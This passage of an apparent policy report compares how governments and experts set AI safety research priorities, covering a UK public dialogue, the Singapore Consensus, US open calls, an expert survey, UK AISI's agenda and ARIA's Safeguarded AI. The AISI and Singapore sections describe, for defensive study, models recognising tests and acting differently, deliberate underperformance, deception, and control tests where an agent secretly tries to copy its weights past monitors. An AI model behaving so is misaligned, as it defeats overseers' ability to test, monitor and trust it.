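The depth of the dialogue helped explain a result that the survey could not explain alone. In early 2024, Ipsos' *AI Skills for Life and Work general public survey findings* covered 1,189 adults. Only 28 per cent of the public felt confident using AI in daily life, according to the summary report of *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bellamy, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), yet most people in the dialogue thought AI tools were easy to use. Seaman and colleagues suggest that the two groups had different skills in mind. People in the dialogue meant getting the result they wanted from a product, whereas the survey also covered risks, ethics and privacy. Officials who saw only the survey might have paid for lessons in using chatbots, when the more serious gap was in knowing when to distrust them.

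Some confusion remained after discussion. Participants tended to mix up AI with other technologies, and some found it hard to say what skills they might need.

The government published the results on 28 January 2026, but its reports give different dates for the dialogue. Bellamy and colleagues date it to February 2024, while Seaman and colleagues write that it drew on a workshop from May 2024 and that workshops with industry would follow in September. The dialogue therefore probably took place between May and September 2024, some 16 to 20 months before publication. In the meantime, the government had renamed the AI Safety Institute, whose expansion was one of the options in the £100 test. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that much had changed in AI since the research began.

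Deliberation took four weeks and accounted for little of this delay. The dialogue was part of a large project that began in November 2023 and finished in March 2025, according to DSIT's *R&D Science and Analysis Programme* (2026). Publication took another ten months. A smaller exercise shows that organisers can work much faster. ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues* brought 40 people to workshops in Liverpool and Cambridge in September 2024, and Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer (2024) reported the results that October in *AI and the Missions for Government*.

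The British dialogue was also less deep than its hours suggest. People from industry and government had discussed the research questions before the public joined. After the public drafted its scenarios, 105 employers, employees and AI specialists refined them in three-hour workshops (Seaman, Douglas and Radukic, 2026, the stakeholder report of *AI Skills for Life and Work*). The public had no further session in which to accept or reject the changes. The dialogue would probably count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, even though its 45 participants spent more than four times as long on the subject as the people who refined their scenarios.

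Barendregt and colleagues describe an exercise that dealt with this problem. Citizens produced the first visions, experts analysed them, and citizens then checked the final recommendations. For the British project, one more evening with the same 45 people might have been enough.

### The case for wide inclusion

*Inclusive foresight* (Loveridge and Street, 2005) reports that most public foresight programmes in the 1990s limited participation to technological experts, and that several concluded later programmes should include more people. Loveridge and Street set out principles for doing this but conceded that nobody had yet used their ideas in practice. Much of the case for inclusion still depends more on argument than on results.

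The substantive argument for participation is that experts miss things. Researchers on MOUNTLAND, a project on Swiss mountain regions, concluded that local people's knowledge and values had broadened their own perspectives and kept scientists working on problems that mattered locally. This is plausible, but it is the project team's opinion of its own work. In a proper test, two groups would write scenarios on the same subject, one with members of the public and one without, and outside judges would compare them. Neither review reports such a test. The difference between the British survey and the dialogue is better evidence because it identifies a specific misunderstanding, although the explanation is still the researchers' interpretation.

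Legitimacy is partly a matter of principle, because people can have a right to be heard about a risk that others impose on them, even if hearing them does not improve the analysis. But participation can damage trust if nothing comes of it. Barendregt and colleagues cite research showing that this disappoints people and makes them less willing to take part again. In a forestry project in Slovakia, bad experiences at earlier public meetings held back the minority participants, most of whom had only a primary education. One said that "they won't take our comments seriously anyway". Neither review measures whether the wider public trusted a decision more because citizens had taken part.

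The argument that participation makes implementation easier has some support. Researchers who wrote about PRELUDE reported that its participants developed a strong feeling of ownership. MOUNTLAND's researchers found that politicians and officials had difficulty using their results, and decided in hindsight that they should have involved these groups from the beginning. Both cases suggest that a project should include the people who will have to use its results, but not necessarily the public. For AI safety research, those people would be funders, regulators and the laboratories that apply new methods.

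Barendregt and colleagues cite four papers, out of 85, with some evidence that members of the public took charge of follow-up work or put recommendations into practice. This is the closest they come to reporting an outcome, and it shows that people acted but not that policy improved. They call for long-term studies of the effects on participants and on policy.

### The case against

The best-documented drawback is the time participation takes. A Swedish forestry project invited 70 people to a half-day workshop, and 14 came. Another project's three workshops drew 57, 9 and 20 people. People also tire of questionnaires, and participants in one project thought a 25-minute one was too long. People are much more willing to be interviewed, with only 2 of 40 refusing in one case, but interviewees don't hear or answer each other. Some researchers worried that deliberation is too slow for policymakers,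 but the two British dialogues suggest it need not be if the organisers have the money and participants ready and publish promptly.

A second worry is dilution, in which expert judgement gets lost among less informed opinions. Participants in CLIMSAVE and a related project, SCENES, helped estimate key figures for computer models, and some said afterwards that they had not known enough to do so. Andersen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which local stakeholders wrote storylines that did not fit the science.

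These failures come from asking people the wrong questions. Members of the public should not estimate how likely an AI model is to hide a dangerous skill, but they could advise the minister on the weights in the earlier example of dividing a research budget.

Broad participation can also make the conclusions blander. PRELUDE's participants looked for common solutions instead of just defending fixed positions, which its researchers saw as a benefit. But participants who seek consensus may also play down the disagreements needed to produce sharply different scenarios.

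Organised interests can also capture an exercise, and inviting more people does not necessarily prevent this. Andersen and colleagues found that representatives of organisations, scientists and students are easier to recruit than farmers or owners of small firms, who lose working time and often receive no pay for attending. The problem is probably worse with open calls, which can invite a broad range of people but draw replies from only a narrow group. A large AI company employs people to answer these calls, while a nurse who distrusts her hospital's new software may never hear about them.

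Deliberation offers more protection because the organisers recruit the participants, but the organisers also control the briefing material and often the list of options. The British dialogue limited this control by letting participants question the information and add their own options. The reviews show who attended and who found it hard to attend, but they do not measure how far organised interests changed the conclusions.

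The risk of capture is a weak reason to keep a foresight exercise narrow. A closed panel on AI safety research would still need people from the companies that build frontier AI, and they would have more influence over the result than they would in a larger group. A government may have good security reasons to close the meeting, but it should then publish who took part and whom they work for or, if even the names are sensitive, let an independent body check the membership.

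## How do governments consult on priorities for AI safety research?

A government that wants advice on AI safety research can gather experts to agree on a text, which gives officials one document to cite. It can also invite anyone to send comments, but officials then have hundreds of letters to compare. A third option is to survey specialists, asking them to score a list of research areas, though the scores may come from very few answers.

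Singapore has gathered experts twice, resulting in the Singapore Consensus. Scientists from the United States and China, the two countries competing hardest over AI, worked on the same text.

### From draft to consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first meeting, on 26 April 2025. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, SCAI's page on the conference results, the field needed technical research areas that experts broadly agree are valuable, and someone had to prioritise them.

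Eight senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, formed the planning committee. They began *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) with a consultation draft that combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, with existing agendas from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Everyone at the conference received the draft. Participants commented in writing and in person, the writers revised the text over several rounds, and the report came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting.

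The participants could hardly have worked so fast without a draft, but the committee had already chosen which earlier agendas to draw on. A problem that all of those agendas neglected would therefore reach the report only if a participant raised it. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two documents is weak evidence that either is right.

The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition followed in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes much the same procedure as in 2025, except that the writers were updating the existing text. All eight committee members stayed and six more joined. The new members included three from Chinese organisations, an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development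 Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies.

Three lead writers, from Harvard, Cambridge and the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, worked with four other coordinators, two of them from IMDA. IMDA, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, provided the secretariat. Seven people named in the report list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, compared with four from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined.

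Neither edition's account of the process mentions a vote, a threshold for agreement or a way of recording dissent. The writers revised the text until they thought it captured "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Contributors took part as individuals, so a company's name on the list does not commit the company to anything.

A Delphi survey would have shown how far opinions differed on each item. Readers of the Consensus cannot tell whether nearly everyone backed an entry or a bare majority did and the rest did not object. This matters most for contested subjects such as open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta and Alibaba have both released such models, and each had an employee among the 2026 contributors. The text treats these models as a serious safety problem, but does not show whether those two people agreed.

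The 2026 edition of the consensus document, which Chinese and American scientists helped write, evidently includes some points that their governments might find awkward. It warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. It also recommends research on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove that they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets. Other parts are bland, which is a common complaint about consensus documents. Most people could support better benchmarks, for example.

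The organisers made agreement easier by looking for what they call areas of mutual interest, where competitors lose little by sharing results. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. Both editions also exclude AI policy research, which probably helped people from 13 countries to agree. But Casper and Mindermann concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

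### What changed between the two editions

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Publication | 8 May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | Risk assessment, development, control, societal resilience |
| AI agents | Part of the main report | Also the subject of a companion report |

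The 2025 edition arranged research priorities around the life of an AI system. Risk assessment covered how likely and severe harm might be, development covered how to specify, build and check a system, and control covered monitoring and intervention once it was in use. Research on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, was only a subsection of control.

In 2026 it became a fourth pillar because, according to Casper and Mindermann, incidents were increasing and efforts to prevent harm were not enough. The new pillar includes responding to incidents, monitoring how AI systems spread and interact across the economy, and building institutions for AI agents. It also changes who might do the research. For example, someone who studies how hospitals recover from cyberattacks has a clearer place in the 2026 edition than in the previous one.

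The report also identified three priorities as critical after the previous year's developments. One was misuse, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. New AI models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Defenders can fix these flaws only if they write and distribute patches quickly enough, so the report called for research on patching and on harder tests of what models can do.

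Another priority was the safety of open-weight models. On common benchmarks, they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the skill. A closed model's developer can block a dangerous request or close a user's account, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The report therefore recommends testing, before a model is released, what it could do if someone retrained it for harm. It also recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard to undo.

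The remaining priority was AI that resists oversight. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in use, which makes the tests less trustworthy. Developers are also using AI systems to supervise other AI systems internally, and people may struggle to check the whole arrangement. The editors want evaluations that work even when a model recognises them, and methods for verifying the AI supervisors.

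The companion report on agents instead sets out ten principles for managing their risks, based partly on what developers already do. Under "least privilege", for instance, an agent that books train tickets would get access to a calendar and a payment card but not to the whole email account. Others require that people can interrupt an agent, trace its identity and understand what it has done. The evidence for the principles varies, and research on systems of several interacting agents is at an early stage.

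The main report informs research funders, and the companion report gave the exercise a second function, as its principles are meant to help companies deploy agents safely. The same experts can contribute to both, and a company's practical experience is a good source of research questions. But a developer who helps describe good practice has an interest in its own practice counting as good, which is a reason to keep the two documents separate, as the organisers did.

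### Who was absent

Neither edition lists anyone from a US federal agency among its contributors, though many American academics, companies and non-profits took part. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes all had people on the 2026 list, as did the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and a Chinese state research academy. The list covers contributors to the report, so an American official might have attended without appearing on it.

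The gap matters because the United States has an active AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose staff would know which testing problems are holding them back. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and has assessed the cyber skills of a third, Kimi K3, with its British counterpart. The companies behind those three models are also missing from the 2026 list, although their work is directly relevant to the priority given to open-weight models.

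Members of the public did not take part either. The exercise is fairly narrow on the grid of breadth and depth, since nearly all the contributors deal with AI professionally. That is reasonable for technical questions but harder to defend for child safety and mental health, two of the seven policy areas in the 2026 edition. No contributor is listed with a child-protection or mental-health organisation, and such groups might have known better than computer scientists which harms were not being measured.

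### A list without a ranking

The 2026 edition goes further than its predecessor towards setting priorities. Besides the three critical priorities, it has a chapter that sorts research directions by policy area: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. By a rough count, the chapter contains 35 directions, some overlapping. The chapter describes them as those experts judge most urgent, but does not rank them or estimate their cost.

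For biological and chemical security, the list includes studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, shared filters for training data, ways to durably remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A health ministry could support any of these, but the report doesn't help it decide whether to spend an extra million on the studies or the screening.

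The entry on child safety and image-based abuse is more useful to a funder. Casper and Mindermann write that the science is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A ministry might respond by putting less money into new detection methods and more effort into standards. The other areas would benefit from a similar judgement about their main obstacles.

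The Consensus is better described as a research agenda than a roadmap, because it has no dated steps. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls it a "globally aligned research roadmap".

There are good reasons not to rank. A hundred people who can agree that two problems are important may disagree about which comes first, particularly if their own grants depend on it. Countries also have different needs. One with no frontier developer might reasonably spend more on resilience than on training methods. The list is still useful to an official who has to show that a proposed programme reflects more than local interest. But it was meant to set priorities, and whoever holds the budget still has to do most of that work.

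### Open calls for comment

Three days after the first Singapore meeting, the United States opened a public consultation. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 29 April 2025. It asked for ideas for a national AI research and development plan to replace the one from 2023, and closed on 29 May.

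The US consultation had a very different purpose from Singapore's. It asked how to rewrite the federal research plan to secure the country's position as the "unrivaled world leader in AI", according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing. The new plan would cover the next three to five years. Safety was a small part of the consultation. *Accelerate AI-Driven Innovation* (2025), a notice from ANSI, the American standards institute, lists "research into AI standards, security, and reliability" alongside new hardware, high-risk research and education for workers.

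NITRD published 333 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. It also said officials would consider earlier comments on the AI Action Plan, the administration's wider programme for AI. The House Science Committee (2026) reported more than 10,000 of those comments.

NITRD explains how its staff prepared the responses for publication, including by removing proprietary and personal information, but gives no method for analysing them. At ten minutes each, 10,000 comments would take one official nearly 1,700 hours to read, about a working year. Officials could have sampled the comments, used software to group them, counted recommendations, or read only comments from organisations they recognised. The choice matters because each method would favour different respondents. For example, counting recommendations would favour organised campaigns, and reading only comments from familiar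 organisations would favour large companies and universities.

It is also hard to find any effect on the result. In July 2025, about eight weeks after the call closed, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended publishing a new research plan, so the administration still intended to produce one. NITRD's website still featured the 2023 version in June 2026, which suggests but doesn't prove that no replacement was out. The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan, which runs to 27 August 2026, does not discuss the research plan, but it counts 54 of the 103 recommendations as partly implemented and only seven as having a completed public output.

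In a budget document for 2026, the National Science Foundation did cite the call's reference to infrastructure for AI research when describing its own work on computing and data. But officials had written that reference before anyone replied, so the agency was citing the government's question as a sign of what the government wanted.

Canada also gave people about a month, in October 2025, to comment on its next national AI strategy. Safety was one of several broad subjects, alongside business adoption, skills and computing infrastructure. A researcher may answer such a call with an excellent case for testing AI agents, but officials will read it beside a manufacturer's request for tax relief, with no common scale for comparing the two.

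Open calls are more transparent than the Singapore process. Anyone can read the 333 American responses and see what a particular company or university asked for, while the Singapore reports name the contributors but don't show who proposed, opposed or removed anything. An open call also lets people contribute whom no organiser would have thought to invite. This is not very useful unless officials say beforehand how they will analyse the responses and afterwards which suggestions they adopted.

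### Scoring the research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks areas of AI safety research, which the Singapore Consensus does not. It was a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, rather than a government consultation, but it was written for funders and policymakers. After consulting about 15 experts, the team divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas. They then invited 515 researchers to take part, starting with those who had written important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them replied, about one in ten.

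Each respondent chose the categories they knew and rated about five areas on average. For importance, they gave their agreement, from 1 to 5, with a statement that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated a statement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied the averages:

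promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. An area needed at least three ratings on each question, which removed 29 of the 105 areas before the ranking began. These were the top six:

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
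| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyber skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured skills | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

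The order is sensitive to individual ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 4, its average importance rating would have fallen to 4.67 and its promise score to 19.83, putting it third. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

The table includes both candidates from the earlier example of a ministry with 60 million euros to divide. Supervision of agents scores 19.70 and tests for hidden skills 18.59. The difference comes almost entirely from importance, since the tractability scores are nearly equal. But respondents rated only areas in the categories they had chosen, so largely different people may have scored the two fields. The gap of 0.29 in importance could mean that supervision matters more, or only that its specialists rate more generously. The ministry would be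 right to conclude that both fields deserve support, but it should not divide the money in proportion to the scores.

Another problem is that the researchers found their experts through important papers, and people who write such papers may favour their own fields. The answers were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether this happened. They find it encouraging that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, but that is roughly what one would expect if people were rating their own specialities. Only one of the 43 respondents who described themselves worked mainly for a government.

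The general pattern is more believable than the exact order. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, and the areas respondents agreed on most all concern evaluation, monitoring or detection. Research on how to design evaluations ranked only 14th, but the 14 people who rated its importance and the 15 who rated its tractability disagreed unusually little. A government could act on that finding with some confidence. It should still heed one respondent's warning that research in the top-ranked area, predicting new abilities, may also help developers produce dangerous ones.

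Multiplying the scores also lowers the ranking of areas that are important but hard to advance with a small budget. Access control, or protecting an AI system from unauthorised use, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Its promise score is therefore about 13.1, well below the 17.0 of the area in 15th place. The low tractability score means that respondents doubted what $10 million could achieve in two years, but they might have answered differently about $200 million over five. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and suggest larger programmes for them, so an official who reads only the top of the ranking will miss some of the work best suited to public money.

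Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) introduces a paper that the security company wrote with RAND and others after consulting more than 20 experts. The paper ranks priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective are shared groundwork, such as common procedures for assessing systems and responding to incidents. The most important tend to need governments or large institutions, and many are among the hardest to carry out, so a small foundation and a finance ministry could sensibly use different lists.

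To rank research priorities, experts have to judge both how serious each risk is and whether research would help. MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study in which experts named competitive pressures and concentrated power among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm over the next five years. Both may be serious, but technical research is unlikely to solve either.

Singapore could add scores to its process with little extra effort. At one minute per item, a participant could rate the 35 directions in the 2026 edition for importance in about 35 minutes, and for tractability in another 35. With 100 participants, even if each skipped two thirds of the list, every direction would get about 33 ratings on each question, roughly twice as many as any area received in the American survey. The organisers could publish the spread of answers beside each average and show the scores of people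 who work in a field separately from everyone else's, so that readers could see which priorities the experts agreed on.

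## How do governments draw up roadmaps for AI safety research?

A research roadmap starts with a checkable goal. In the earlier example, a ministry wants inspectors to be able to detect a model's hidden skills by 2030. "Detect" is too vague, so the planners might ask inspectors to find nine in ten deliberately hidden skills while wrongly flagging no more than one in twenty models with no hidden skills. They then list the gaps between this goal and current practice. For example, there may be no shared set of models with known hidden skills, and few laboratories may be able to repeat the work.

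Next, the planners work out which steps depend on others. In the example, the three year-long steps from 2027 to 2029 have to follow one another, so none of them has any slack. In the last step, a second laboratory repeats the results. It needs nine months to hire staff for this, which leaves 15 months to spare.

The planners also set milestones, which are dated results that outsiders can check, and release money as researchers reach them. At review points, a named person decides whether to continue, change or stop the research. Milestones show whether the research is on schedule, but the reviewer should also ask whether the goal is still worth reaching, because in AI safety that can change before the first milestone.

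### Planning around a moving target

Roadmaps work well when the people who write them also control the pace of change. Chip companies used to agree on targets for the next generation of chips and then spend what it took to meet them. Safety researchers lack this control because AI developers decide how fast the systems change.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an idea of the speed. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, compared with just over 10 per cent of the time in early 2024. At that rate, performance over a three-year roadmap would grow by a factor of

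2^(36/8) ≈ 23

By spring 2026, UK AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up on its cyber tests and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A doubling every six months would mean a 64-fold increase over three years. These figures describe scores on particular tests, so they don't mean that a safety problem becomes 23 or 64 times harder. But a method that researchers design for first-year models may have to work on very different ones in the third year.

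Progress can also make research unnecessary. A government may pay for a specialised tool that ordinary AI products can replace before it is finished.

### AISI's research agenda

AISI, set up in November 2023, published its research agenda on 6 May 2025. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk.

| Risk area | What AISI studies | Example of planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI help with attacks on computer systems | Simulated company networks where an agent attempts a whole attack |
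| Dual-use science | Misuse of AI's scientific skills | Details withheld |
| Criminal misuse | AI help with other crimes | Comparing people who use AI with people who use internet search |
| Autonomous systems | AI that escapes human oversight | Tests for models that deliberately underperform |
| Societal resilience | Effects of AI's spread through society | Evidence on overreliance and on agents destabilising markets |
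| Human influence | Manipulation and deception of people | Studies of long contact with AI that seeks a relationship |

Two other teams work on evaluation methods. One checks whether the evaluations are statistically sound, and the other tries to get the best performance out of each model so that officials do not underestimate what it can do.

The work on solutions covers safeguards, control and alignment. Safeguards researchers attack the barriers meant to stop people misusing a model. Control researchers assume that a model may have harmful aims and test whether monitoring and restricted access would stop it from acting on them. For these tests, AISI has built ControlArena, a set of environments that imitate an AI company's own systems. Researchers give an agent a legitimate task and a secret one, such as copying the model's weights, and check whether the monitoring detects the secret task.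 Alignment researchers try to ensure that a model does not attempt harm in the first place. AISI has started with honesty because a deceptive model could hide evidence of other problems.

UK AISI looks for research gaps by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In one sketch, the claim is that an agent working inside an AI company would not leak sensitive data. The claim holds only if the testers brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, the controls work as well in use as they did in testing, and the developer extrapolated cautiously from the results. Researchers can then look for evidence for each condition, and any condition without good evidence becomes a research problem. AISI's alignment team says it wants to turn such gaps into well-defined problems in existing academic fields so that outside researchers can work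 on them.

The alignment plans also have steps that depend on others. In a method called debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge assess an answer that is too complex to check directly. A dishonest system may be able to quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. UK AISI wants to solve this and related problems before anyone relies on such methods in practice.

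AISI gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, to risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and to solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver. These are sensible grounds for including a subject, but AISI does not publish a ranking or say how it weighed one factor against another. A university deciding whether to hire for control or for safeguards research would find good problems in both but no guidance on which is more urgent.

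The document is a research agenda, which AISI calls "a snapshot in time". It has no dated milestones, budget or measures of success. The dependencies in the alignment work are the part most like a roadmap. The trade press nevertheless treated the document as a plan, and UKAuthority headlined its article *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*.

UK AISI gives no date for a new edition, so outsiders have to work out what has changed from its other publications. The agenda mentioned AI-generated child sexual abuse material only as an emerging area, but in December 2025 AISI described its approach to preventing such material with government and outside experts. Societal resilience, new to the programme in 2025, became part of a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The cyber work has moved especially fast. The agenda listed multi-step simulated attacks as a future objective, and a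 year later AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of them from start to finish. AISI will presumably need harder simulations to measure the next models.

AISI can easily revise the agenda because it employs many of the researchers itself, can move them between projects, and has not promised anyone results by a particular date. The disadvantage is that Parliament cannot tell whether the work is late or whether AISI has quietly dropped part of it. Publishing numbered editions, each with a short list of changes, would largely solve this without committing AISI to dates it can't keep.

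### The American plan

The US national AI research and development plan is also an agenda. The 2023 edition still appears to be the latest, although in 2025 officials asked the public for ideas for a replacement. It sets out nine broad strategies for federal agencies. One is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and another is to measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks. The plan has no dated milestones for either, and no numerical measures of whether the agencies have succeeded.

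The plan also has no research budget, since each agency funds its own work. Parts of it can therefore go out of date without a funding decision forcing anyone to review them. Earlier editions came out in 2016 and 2019, so the government has taken three or four years between revisions, and several agencies have to agree on each new text. An agency can change its own research sooner, but then the national plan no longer describes what the government is doing.

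### A roadmap with money behind it

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious, risky research, took the opposite approach with its Safeguarded AI programme. It committed £59 million over four years (ARIA, 2024) to a programme with a demonstrable goal, connected technical areas and, later, dated milestones.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that set out the programme, began from a weakness in existing safety tests. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but if they find none, a user may still discover it with a different prompt. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form:

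P(unsafe outcome | AI system, C) ≤ p, for every C in I

Here C is one set of starting conditions, I is the collection of all such sets that might plausibly occur, and p is the highest acceptable probability of an unsafe outcome. Under one specification in the thesis, the system would need to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing.

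For an electricity grid, engineers would work with AI assistants to write a mathematical model of demand, weather and equipment faults, and specify an acceptable risk of blackouts. A more powerful AI, kept in a secure environment, would design a controller and a proof that it meets the specification. A simple program would then check the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and the engineers would install the controller only if the proof passed. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

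The guarantee covers only what is in the model. If nobody included the failure of a particular type of transformer, the proof does not cover it. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models, and wanted software to watch for conditions that the models did not include.

He divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection he expected from sceptics. They might say that nobody can define safety formally in the real world, so Technical Area 1 would build tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. They might say that provably safe systems would be too weak to compete, so Technical Area 2 would develop the machine learning to make them perform well. They might also say that industry would ignore such systems, so Technical Area 3 would use one in a real business.

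Dalrymple's larger aim was for governments and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they would have reason to cooperate if this approach made AI safe within 15 years and gave them more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they are specific enough for critics to dispute.

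Dalrymple had planned to fund applications last. After feedback on the first version, he moved some early application projects to second place, just after the mathematical theory, so that users could say what they needed before others built it. ARIA had not yet awarded the contracts, so the change required little more than editing the plan.

By April 2025, the plan was more specific. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals for the machine-learning work, gave these milestones:

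| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning team approves the requirements for the software and user interfaces |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four areas |
| September 2026 | The theory researchers hand over a full specification of the modelling language |
| August–September 2027 | The software teams finish and hand maintenance to the machine-learning organisation |
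| End of 2027 | The application teams deliver products or working pilots |

Two of the five milestones relied on a machine-learning organisation that ARIA had not yet chosen, and the software teams had only about a year to implement the full specification. Readers could see both risks in advance because the dates were listed beside the dependencies.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning organisation £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget. It would first split £1 million between up to five teams, which would have three and a half months to write full proposals. Applications for the £18 million award would close on 1 October 2025. ARIA warned from the start that it might "fund zero teams" if none was convincing enough.

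ARIA never made the award. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple said the decision was "driven by the speed of progress in frontier AI capabilities". Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, also indicated rapid progress. He now expected general models to acquire many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay a special team to develop.

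The stated reason for cancelling the award was faster AI progress. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, repeats this reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, and says that the £18 million went to the tools in Technical Area 1. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This second reason explains why the programme's goal changed to making society more resilient by verifying important software and infrastructure.

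ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, though it let existing projects finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available, which made tools to defend against such AI more urgent. ARIA therefore moved its applications work to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22 million.

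This is ARIA's own account of its decision, and organisations tend to describe their changes of plan as far-sighted. METR's measurements give the account some independent support, but they cover AI's ability to complete software and research tasks and do not directly show that general models can write sound mathematical models of a power grid or prove a controller safe. If those abilities come later than Dalrymple expected, the programme may turn out to have needed the specialised team.

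The cancelled award would have paid for more than technical work. ARIA wanted a non-profit with strong security and a board to decide which results were safe to release, because the same capabilities could help people do harm. If commercial models supply those capabilities instead, the models' developers will decide what is safe to release. The new thesis has a strand on governance, but it cannot replace an organisation that controls the technology.

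### What made it possible to stop

ARIA could stop because it had divided the money into stages. It had set aside £1 million to prepare for a decision on whether to spend £18 million, and it had told applicants that there might be no winner. If it had changed its mind six months later, it might have had to close a new non-profit with staff, a board and secure offices.

Stopping still had drawbacks, many of them for other people. Applicants were preparing proposals of 30 to 50 pages and had to find conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Others had to take over approving requirements and maintaining the software. ARIA did not publish the full revised thesis until May 2026, about six months after the interview, and the programme ends in late 2027.

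ARIA had the right to stop the selection but no rule for when to do so. Dalrymple said that abandoning it so close to the deadline had not occurred to him. When he mentioned to colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive soon agreed. The decision was quick and probably sound, but it depended on a colleague raising the idea in conversation.

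The call for proposals contained most of what ARIA needed for a stopping rule. Applicants had to choose measures of progress, test existing AI products on them, and predict how the results would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. Suppose existing products can prove 20 of 100 test properties. A team predicts 80 by the end of 2027, and expects general models to reach 50 by then without its help. The team's work would add the other 30. ARIA could agree in advance to review the award if general models reached 50 a year early, since the team's work would then probably add much less. A review would be better than automatic cancellation, because models might do well on the test and still fail on real systems.

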